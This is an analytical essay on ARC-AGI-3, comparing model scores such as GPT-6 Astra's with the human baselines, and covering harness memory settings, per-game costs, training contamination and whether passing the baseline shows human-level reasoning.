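On hard levels like these, the baseline describes the more able or more persistent players. These two groups may use different numbers of moves, since someone who keeps trying for half an hour can finish with a very high count. But a player who never understood the game would have needed even more moves, and the median doesn't reflect that. ARC Prize's documentation describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance", which is more accurate than "the typical person".

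Researchers can include people who fail in the human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) evaluates a model on several sets of games, including AI GameStore, which was played by 106 online participants. Its human reference for AI GameStore is the median score of everyone who played each game. This wouldn't work directly with ARC-AGI-3, because someone who doesn't finish a level has no final number of moves. When fewer than half of the players finish a level, the median participant has failed, so any model that finishes it has done better.

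A Hacker News user called Imnimo suggested a better way to put the scores in context, which is to consider what an AI would score if it copied the moves of a randomly chosen tester in each game. It would get the average score of the people in the study, including those who got stuck.

ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games implies that the average tester scored at most 64%. A player's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels they finished, and the foundation lists how many levels the ten most successful players finished in each game. Averaged over all the players and then over the games, this share is between 59% and 64%, depending on how far the players outside the top ten got. The true average score must be lower, because about half of the people who finish a level need more moves than the baseline. If they lose as much as the finishers in the worked example above, the average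 would be around 50%.

This estimate implies that a model can score below 100% and still do better than the average tester. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness was probably above the average tester's score, if the hidden games are about as hard for people as the public ones.

### GPT-6 Astra against the median player

ARC Prize found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider adapter, had clearly passed the baseline. At its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer moves than the median player on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score leaves out most of this lead. On a level where a model uses 51.7% fewer moves than the baseline, the squared ratio of baseline moves to model moves is about 4.3, but the cap reduces it to 1.15.

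In August 2025, the foundation wrote that action efficiency showed "a clear divide" between people and AI. Before the full launch, it still expected that a model able to finish a game might need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. It now says that only brute-force methods need so many extra moves. The best models show a "binary-like pattern", in which a model that has understood how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

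Other systems show the same pattern on the public games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 levels and scored 59.4%. It typically needed 23% fewer moves than the baseline on the levels it cleared, and matched or beat the baseline on 66% of them. It lost most of its points on levels it didn't finish.

*OPINE-World* reports similar results for Claude Opus 4.8. The model scored 1.5% on the public games by itself and 78.4% as part of a system that simulates each game in code. The paper lists six games that this system finished and a rival system didn't. The OPINE-World system took 2,578 moves to finish all six, compared with a human baseline of 3,994, but it took more moves than the baseline in one game (417 compared with 317).

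These results are weaker evidence than Astra's because they come only from public games and measure an agent's efficiency only on the levels it cleared. Astra also played hidden games, and with the adapter it scored 98.6% on them at this setting, so it can't have left many levels unfinished.

The result shows that Astra needs less interaction with an unfamiliar game than the median person who finishes it, but Astra was much more expensive. Its run on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants roughly $13 per game before bonuses. The participants also had little reason to save moves, so part of the gap in moves may reflect how they chose to play. But Astra used less than half as many moves, and a different bonus probably wouldn't have closed the whole gap.

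Astra's lead is so large that the choice between ARC Prize's two baselines, the second-best player and the median, hardly matters. In the games ARC Prize changed in April, switching the baseline from the second-best player to the median raised the total by only about 11%, so even the second-best players would usually have needed far more moves than Astra. The best first attempt on each level would be a harder standard. ARC Prize recorded those attempts, but its published comparison with Astra uses only the median.

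## Whether people and models sit the same test

A human baseline is only useful if people and models take the test under similar conditions. ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for both, so that neither benefits from extra information or strategy. On ARC-AGI-3 the conditions are similar in most respects, but they differ greatly in memory. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, whereas one of the two official harnesses discards a model's private reasoning after every move. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% with that harness and 97.5% with the other.

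### Instructions and attempts

The human testers got no instructions for the games, while every model gets the same short prompt. The version printed in *ARC-AGI-3* states that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. Neither the testers nor the models learn the rules in advance. OpenAI notes that models also don't know how ARC Prize will score them, so they have no more reason to save moves than the testers had.

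ARC Prize has since changed the prompt, though, to explicitly invite models to pass information to their next turn, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a series of posts from about the start of June 2026. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Some of the scores below 1% from the spring therefore come from models that weren't clearly invited to take notes. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%, apparently with the new prompt, so the old wording probably wasn't the main reason for the low scores.

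ARC Prize scores a single run of a model, just as testers had one attempt at each game. But it often repeats the test at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model thinks before it answers, and the headline figure is usually the best of these runs. GPT-6 Astra had six runs with each harness. Its scores with the provider adapter average 98.3%, so picking the best one (99.9%) added less than two points.

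People also had a small advantage. They played about nine games per session and could learn what such games are usually like, while a model's notes last for only one game. Models may have gained similar experience from their training data.

### Colours for people, numbers for models

A human tester sees a coloured picture and presses buttons or keys, while a model usually gets the picture as numbers. In ARC-AGI-3, each frame is a 64-by-64 table of colour codes, or 4,096 numbers. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that the model answers with the name of an action and must also give two coordinates between 0 and 63 to click on a cell.

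People can see at a glance that some cells form a square, while a model has to work this out from numbers that are far apart in the text. But the model can read off exact positions that a person would have to find by counting cells. It's hard to say in general whether these differences favour people or models.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the input format isn't what holds models back. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, given the same input. But the harness let the model process the frames with Python code, so the result shows only that the numeric input contains enough information to win, not that a model can read it unaided. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of that, because ARC Prize leaves code execution off by default.

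### Time and tools

Human testers had at most 30 minutes per game. For models, ARC Prize limits moves and spending instead, so a model can think about a move for as long as its budget allows. This difference probably had little effect on the results, because people who failed typically stopped after about six minutes and the leading models rarely need close to the maximum number of moves.

Official runs are also fairly well matched on tools. ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web unless it says so, and web searches could leak hidden tasks. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. However, a model could be using tools inside its developer's own systems, where ARC Prize can't see them.

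Unofficial harnesses often provide tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in one called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. Nine of 13 testers finished tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols. In that game, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against the game. The foundation treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, and the human baseline doesn't apply to them, since the nearest human equivalent would be a programmer with a laptop. The same is true of the 99% that Zeng and colleagues reached on the public games, where the model wrote each game's rules as a program.

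### What each harness remembers

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests by itself, so each time it chooses a move, the harness must send it the information it needs about the game so far. Reasoning models typically produce a long private chain of reasoning and then a short visible reply. The standard harness keeps the replies, including any notes the model wrote in them, and discards the private reasoning.

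Suppose a model presses a key, sees a wall move, and rules out three of four possible explanations in its private reasoning. If its reply contains only the next move, on the following turn it can still see that the wall moved, but it has to consider all four explanations again. To avoid this, it has to include its conclusion in the reply.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that the standard harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Even at one character per cell, that limit allows at most 42 frames. The human baseline averages about 680 moves per game in the 15 public games that ARC Prize revised in April. Late in a long game, a model could therefore see only a small part of what had happened, and its old notes would presumably have been dropped too unless it had repeated them.

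The provider adapter changes both. It preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces older material with a summary instead of deleting it (compaction).

Astra became quite good at taking notes with the standard harness. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player faced. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than other models' notes.

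### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

OpenAI began looking into the harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. On 29 July 2026 it published an experiment in which it turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two ordinary settings in its programming interface (API) that ChatGPT also uses. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as many output tokens (chunks of text).

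OpenAI reports that the model thought less before each move, because it no longer had to reinterpret the game each time, and followed more coherent strategies. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six. The company also estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, close to the figure of around 50% that the foundation's completion data suggest. So even with its memory restored, this model scored lower than the average tester.

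Two comparisons made at the time were misleading because they set OpenAI's 38.3%, a score on the public games, against scores on the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with the official 7.8%, which makes the gain look almost fivefold. On the same public games, the score slightly less than tripled. OpenAI's 38.3% also seemed to beat the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's score. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at its "high" setting, for lack of time, and the model might have done better at "max".

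ARC Prize first defended its approach as a way to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, Chollet then said that harnesses are off limits if they are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but that general API settings are acceptable if any customer can use them. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. He also said ARC Prize had long been discussing with OpenAI how to test its models, especially regarding compaction.

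This was a change from the spring, when *ARC-AGI-3* ruled out harnesses on the official leaderboard on the grounds that future AGI systems won't need "task-specific external handholding". The paper's main evidence was the Duke harness, which did so well on the tr87 variant but left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another game, bp35. This is a good argument against software that people have designed around games they know, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI developed for its ordinary products. The paper itself predicted that the best harness ideas would move into developers' own systems, as chain-of-thought prompting (having a model reason in steps before it answers) already had.

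### The same models with both harnesses

Since September, ARC Prize has reported scores from both set-ups. These are the pairs for four leading models on the semi-private games:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

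Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores come directly from the foundation. For the other three models, the standard scores come from Faisal, and ARC Prize's *Results* page confirms the higher score in each pair. All four adapter scores are close to the maximum, so the differences mostly reflect how well each model performs with the standard harness.

The semi-private results confirm OpenAI's main point. OpenAI had tested its own model on public games, while ARC Prize ran these tests itself, on hidden ones. Astra's results at each reasoning setting show more about where the gap comes from:

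| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost per game | Adapter cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with private reasoning set to "none" as with it set to "low". This is possibly because at "none" the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it does some of its reasoning privately, which the harness doesn't keep. That would fit OpenAI's diagnosis, but one run per setting is weak evidence.

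The top row also suggests that discarded reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain. If the model does no private reasoning at "none", the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain presumably comes from how the adapter handles long histories.

The adapter performed better and was also more efficient. ARC Prize found that, among the games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

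*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch. These revisions did not change the ARC-AGI-3 result, since the foundation's results page still listed GPT-6 at 99.95% in November.

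### Which harness is fairer?

The argument for the adapter is that people remember their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's testers played each game in one sitting and could build on what they had worked out a few moves earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap the testers didn't have, so its score partly measures how well it writes notes to itself. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and that its products run them that way.

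ARC Prize argues that models from different companies can only be compared through a common interface, which the standard harness provides. With the adapter, each developer supplies its own memory system, and outsiders can't read some of what passes through it. The foundation also holds that the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve a game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. A model can still write its conclusions into its reply, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that this can work well.

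A common interface can still favour some models over others. A model that has learned to do most of its thinking in private loses more than one that thinks in its replies. The models also may not all have had the same interface. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

The adapter is the better choice for comparisons with people, because the human baseline comes from players with intact memories. The standard harness is useful for comparing models, as long as readers understand that it tests note-taking as well as play. ARC Prize could get a human baseline for this harness by having a different person make each move, working only from the previous players' notes and the most recent frames. Most groups would surely do worse than a single player with a normal memory, but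 nobody knows by how much.

The adapter doesn't reproduce human memory exactly either. Both harnesses, including the standard one, let a model look back at recent frames cell by cell, which no person could do from memory, and write notes, although the human testers had no scratch pad.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the average human tester with either harness, assuming that the average tester scores about 48% to 50% and that the hidden games are about as hard for people as the public ones. On the same assumptions, Gemini 4 Argon roughly matches the average tester with the standard harness and scores far above that average with the adapter. Only adapter runs support the stronger claim that a model plays as efficiently as the median person who finishes.

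### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid each participant $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game attempted. On these figures, the model costs about 27 times as much per game as a person.

That comparison overstates Astra's cost relative to people's, because Astra finished essentially every game and people didn't. The $12.78 also excludes the $5 bonus for each finished game. If participants finished 42% of their games, as they did in the public set, a nine-game session produced about 3.8 finished games and cost $134 with bonuses, or about $35 per finished game. Astra cost roughly ten times as much.

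ARC Prize also suggests a much lower estimate of the human cost, based on the energy a brain uses. It considers this closer to an AI's running cost, since most of a participant's fee pays for their time and willingness to come. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. That is less than a tenth of a cent per game, making Astra about 500,000 times as expensive as a person.

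But ARC Prize calculates model costs from retail prices, which have to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. Comparing those prices with the energy used by a brain therefore compares a full price with a single input. An energy comparison would need the amount of electricity that Astra's run consumed. The human figure to compare with a retail price is what someone has to pay to get a game finished, which was about $35 in this study. Even that may be high for routine work, because the participants earned at least $77 an hour for a one-off visit.

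Spending limits have also varied between models. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems below that amount, according to a note on it. After Opus 4.8 went over the limit, the foundation announced a maximum cost per game. All 12 of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000, and the foundation's post about them doesn't mention the cap. A $10,000 cap spread evenly over 55 games would allow about $182 per game, roughly half of what Astra's best run cost per game.

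Models are expensive to run on ARC-AGI-3 partly because they have to process a new frame for each of hundreds of moves. On the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, they were already cheaper than people in December 2025.

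## Whether passing a human baseline shows human-level reasoning

People who read a high ARC-AGI score as proof of human-level reasoning rely on an argument with several steps:

1. The tasks require reasoning about problems that are new to the solver.
2. The model passes the human baseline.
3. It passes by using the ability that the designers wanted to test.
4. That ability carries over to other work.
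5. Therefore, the model reasons at a human level.

The leading models have passed several human baselines, but this is evidence of human-level reasoning only if the other steps in the argument also hold. A pocket calculator does long division better than people do, but people don't conclude that it reasons like a person, because it follows a fixed procedure and can do little else.

### How practice can make a new puzzle familiar

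Hidden tasks stop a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on so many similar puzzles that it has little left to work out. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A model generates puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the cycle, possibly for millions of puzzles.

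In the invented puzzle described earlier, colour spreads along a row. Someone who has never seen such a puzzle has to come up with the idea of spreading colour. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles in which colour spreads upwards, diagonally or until it meets a wall only has to recognise the variant. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, so by his definition, getting the same score after more practice shows less intelligence.

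Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) show in *ConceptARC at Scale* how far extra examples can replace reasoning. They trained a small network of 18 million parameters from scratch on 1,600 new ARC-style tasks. It solved 17.6% of the test grids with three examples per task and 77.4% with 24, more than any of the much larger reasoning models in the study, which were given only three. The extra examples followed exactly the same rules as the test grids, so practice on rules that were only similar would presumably help less.

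Competition entrants openly train on generated puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that the 2025 winning team trained its model on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies of puzzles. The model still solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so training on similar puzzles was not enough to solve the benchmark, at least for a model with no more than 4 billion parameters.

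### What Gemini 3's colour code proves

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have had enough of this practice to make both grid-based versions weaker tests of adaptation. Its published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain which digit stands for which colour, but Gemini wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct pairings.

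A lucky guess is unlikely, so Gemini was almost certainly trained on ARC data. That isn't surprising, because the colour code has been public since 2019 and the foundation publishes training tasks for developers to use. The line doesn't show that Gemini was trained on any hidden task, that Google had generated look-alike puzzles, or that this exposure raised the score. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped.

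Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the effect in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks both with the usual digits and with each digit replaced by an arbitrary symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. With the symbols, its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

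The puzzles hadn't changed, so a solver that reasoned only about shapes and positions should have done equally well. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has overfitted to the digits. But part of the drop may come from how language models read text, which is in chunks. Rows of punctuation may break into chunks less regularly than rows of digits, which would make the grid harder to read. Either way, the model kept about four fifths of its score on the first version and two thirds on the second. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and the result may not hold for models that now score above 95%.

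Lower scores on semi-private tasks than on public ones are another, weaker sign of contamination. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported this gap for many models and suggested that the public tasks had probably leaked into their training data. But the semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 are harder, and even the search program that won in 2020 did much worse on them.

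### Games built to differ from the public ones

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to fix this problem. Most of its games are hidden, whereas most ARC-AGI-2 tasks are public, and the hidden games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. The designers also checked that games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needed a 200-line solution, the games would have been too similar if a program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

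The foundation also wants to keep systems trained on generated look-alike games off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. The public games came out in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so OpenAI had time to generate similar games, though there is no public evidence that it did. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have seen the public games in training, and treats its own near-perfect results as saturation of the public set only. Astra's semi-private score avoids that problem, but Astra may still have practiced on games of the same general kind.

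Human testers also bring experience to the tasks. A tester who has played video games will guess at once that the square that moves when they press a key is their character. Novelty is a matter of degree for both people and models, and nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how much relevant practice a model has had. The claim that the tasks are new to the models is doubtful for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and more plausible for ARC-AGI-3.

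### Intended rules and shortcuts

A model can also reach a correct answer for the wrong reason. To see how often this happens, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They gave 480 test grids to three models from 2025 and asked for the answer and the rule in words. People had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study and written down their rules. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong.

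The table shows results for models that read the grids as text and could run code. The last four columns break down the rules behind correct answers only.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
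| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it solved only 55% of the grids using the intended rule. People did so for about 67%, assuming that their unclear rules were correct as often as their clear ones.

In one puzzle, the solver had to notice which colour was out of place. o3 let the colour with the higher code number overwrite the other. This worked on the examples only because the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number in both. People couldn't have made that mistake, because they saw coloured pictures rather than numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they were given numbers.

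The study has other limits. Judging the rules took some interpretation. When the researchers ran models three times on a subset, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A stated rule may also differ from how the model found the answer, although rule and grid matched in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. Finding an unintended rule that fits every example is still a kind of reasoning, though such a rule is less likely than the intended one to work on the next grid.

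In the study, o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples. A model that relied heavily on such shortcuts would therefore be unlikely to score very high. GPT-6.2 misses 4.2% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. If shortcuts failed as often there as they did for o3, the model could have used them on at most about 9% of tasks, or about 21% if its second guess was independent of its first. These limits are rough because shortcuts may be more reliable on some puzzles than on others, but the 2025 figures probably overstate how much the best current models depend on them.

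Accuracy can also understate a model's understanding. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it solved 29.2% of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often misread the grid's size or put an object in slightly the wrong place.

### Using the same rule in other ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested models on five other uses of the rules in ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks. The models had to write a program for each rule, judge whether five pairs of grids followed it, make up a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

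The five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 new tasks that the researchers made by hand, the range was 1% to 8%.

Some of that drop is expected, because a model with an independent 88% chance of passing each of five tests would pass all five only 53% of the time. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. More importantly, nobody gave people the same five tests. For the new tasks, the researchers only checked that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve the ordinary puzzle. Many people who can solve an ARC puzzle couldn't write a program for it, so the 1% to 8% doesn't show that models understand the rules less well than people do.

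Beger and colleagues put more weight on inconsistency. When a model had written a correct program but then failed another test of the same rule, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, so low agreement is expected. The models also took each test in a fresh session, where they couldn't see their program. Still, the result shows that a model that writes a rule down correctly may not apply it correctly the next time. In a smaller trial on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, it failed at least one of ten new versions on 15 of the tasks.

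ARC-AGI gives models credit for some rules that are only partly right, because each task has just one or two test grids. *ConceptARC at Scale* uses ten per task. The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. It had evidently often found a rule that was partly right, or made mistakes applying the rule.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal states and found some evidence of abstraction. Tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar states, even when the scenes and rules were quite different. When a task was compared with one that shared its operation and one that didn't, the matching task was closer 73% of the time in the middle layers, against 50% expected by chance. Controlling for how the grids looked reduced this only to 72%. The researchers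 haven't shown that the model uses this structure to solve tasks. All the models in the study are open ones, well behind the commercial leaders.

### How people's mistakes compare with models' mistakes

If models reasoned as people do, they should tend to make similar mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared 6,261 distinct wrong answers from people with 4,166 from open reasoning models. They started with a correct program for each ARC-AGI-1 task and had a language model change a few lines until the program produced the exact wrong answer a person or model had given. If changing "pick the least common object" to "pick the rightmost object" reproduces the mistake, the solver may have followed that simpler rule.

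The method reproduced about half of the mistakes of both people and models. Both tended to use rules that were too simple, accept rules that explained only some of the examples, and connect unrelated features. On the training tasks, the programs for people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, the programs shrank by only 5%, so the method itself doesn't explain most of the difference.

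This evidence of similarity is limited because the search covers only programs close to the correct one. It will find near-misses in both groups but not stranger errors. People and models may differ most in the other half of the mistakes.

The same data show that ambiguous puzzles, raised earlier as a possible reason for people's low scores, explain few of the human mistakes that the method reproduced, at least on ARC-AGI-1. Only 1.7% of these mistakes came from a rule that fitted every example. About 21% came from rules that fitted some of the examples, and the other 77% or so came from rules that fitted none.

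When Beger and colleagues asked models to spot faulty pairs, the models generally had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers given by people. On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of people's wrong answers but only 2% of those made by damaging a correct program. Outside ARC, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem can make people and language models fail in similar ways.

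But people and models with similar average scores can be good at quite different kinds of puzzles. On ConceptARC, people solved 89% of the "clean up" puzzles, which involve removing stray cells from a picture, and o3 solved 47%. On counting puzzles, people solved 61% and o3 solved 80%. Clean-up puzzles require the solver to reproduce a large grid exactly, while the answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row.

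### What Astra wrote down while playing

For ARC-AGI-3, the notes that GPT-6 Astra carried from one move to the next are the most interesting evidence about method. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols. In the game s5i5, which involves rotating and extending mechanisms, it noted the level, the rotation of a hub, the lengths of the parts and which screen coordinates controlled which part. It also wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10.

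These notes seem to show the ability the designers wanted to test. The game came without instructions, so the model had to discover the parts and controls by playing, and it then used its notes to plan several moves ahead. Looking up familiar solutions wouldn't require a new notation for each game.

This evidence is limited because the foundation chose the examples and hasn't reported how often the notes were wrong. The readable notes are also most useful for understanding runs with the standard harness. Astra's near-perfect score came with the provider adapter, where outsiders can't read the retained reasoning, so observers know least about how the model played in its best runs.

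An experiment on a different model suggests that exact descriptions like these improve play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten public games with the longest human baselines. The model scored 72.9% when it recorded the rules as a program that it could run and check, and 58.8% when it had to describe them in prose. In one level, the model with prose notes kept returning to the same question about how pieces connect and needed 1,219 moves, compared with 279 when it used a program.

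### Does the ability carry over?

The nearest test of transfer is DiG-bench, a set of games with unknown rules that uses short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of its 21 public games at maximum reasoning effort with a basic harness, and all 21 with their own software. On MazeBench, a long exploration game, Astra with that software matched the median of the 50 best human players. DiG-bench was released in August 2026, only weeks before Astra, which left little time to train on similar games. So the skill isn't confined to ARC's coloured grids, although these are still games with fixed rules and a clear way to win.

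Results on paid work are lower. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al.) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

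Models have improved very quickly at practical work, but ARC-AGI-3 scores are a poor guide to how well they do it. With the provider adapter, Astra scores two points higher than Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, yet it completes about half as many freelance projects to a professional standard. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads on ARC-AGI-3 as well as on freelance projects. Two models are too few to show which harness's scores better predict performance on practical work.

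Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

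The standards in both tests come from professionals, and most people couldn't meet them either. An average adult would probably complete few of the freelance projects. The results show only that a model can score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and still fail at work that trained people do every day, not that models reason less well than the average person.

In mathematics, models have gone far beyond any ordinary human baseline. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Nobody can solve such problems by recalling a known answer, so solving them is stronger evidence of reasoning about new problems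 than any ARC-AGI score.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues explained this uneven pattern by arguing that reasoning models work reliably where their training covers the subject well and the answer can be checked. Mathematical proofs and ARC puzzles meet both conditions, but much of Epoch AI's work doesn't, because no program can check whether a researcher has picked the most important finding. They also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" belonged to science fiction. The proofs of the following autumn make that judgement look too confident, at least for mathematics.

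The evidence therefore supports limited transfer. The models can work out unfamiliar rules in several formats and prove theorems that experts had failed to prove, but they are less reliable when they must also decide what a good result would be. "Human-level reasoning" is too coarse a description, since the models are much better than nearly everyone at some work and worse than a competent employee at other work.

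### Is Astra AGI?

Astra's release in September 2026 set off a public argument about this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed that the model was AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus challenged him on the day of the release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and said reports pointed to a genuine advance. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds them.

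His main doubt was how robust that ability is. He expected the system to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be checked. He complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works and had given early access to enthusiasts but not to sceptics. He labelled his assessment "VERY tentative". The later results from freelance projects, Epoch AI's tasks and mathematics fit his prediction well, although he didn't predict how far progress in mathematics would go.

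ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI, even though the model had just surpassed the human baseline on the foundation's newest test. It called the results "a major milestone" and a sign of progress towards generalization. But it had said when ARC-AGI-3 launched that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. This position is reasonable, and Epoch AI's results support it. Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game have to discover the goal, but there always is one, and they find out when they reach it. Researchers, by contrast, often have to decide which question is worth answering and when the answer is good enough.

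## Replacing a benchmark when models catch up with people

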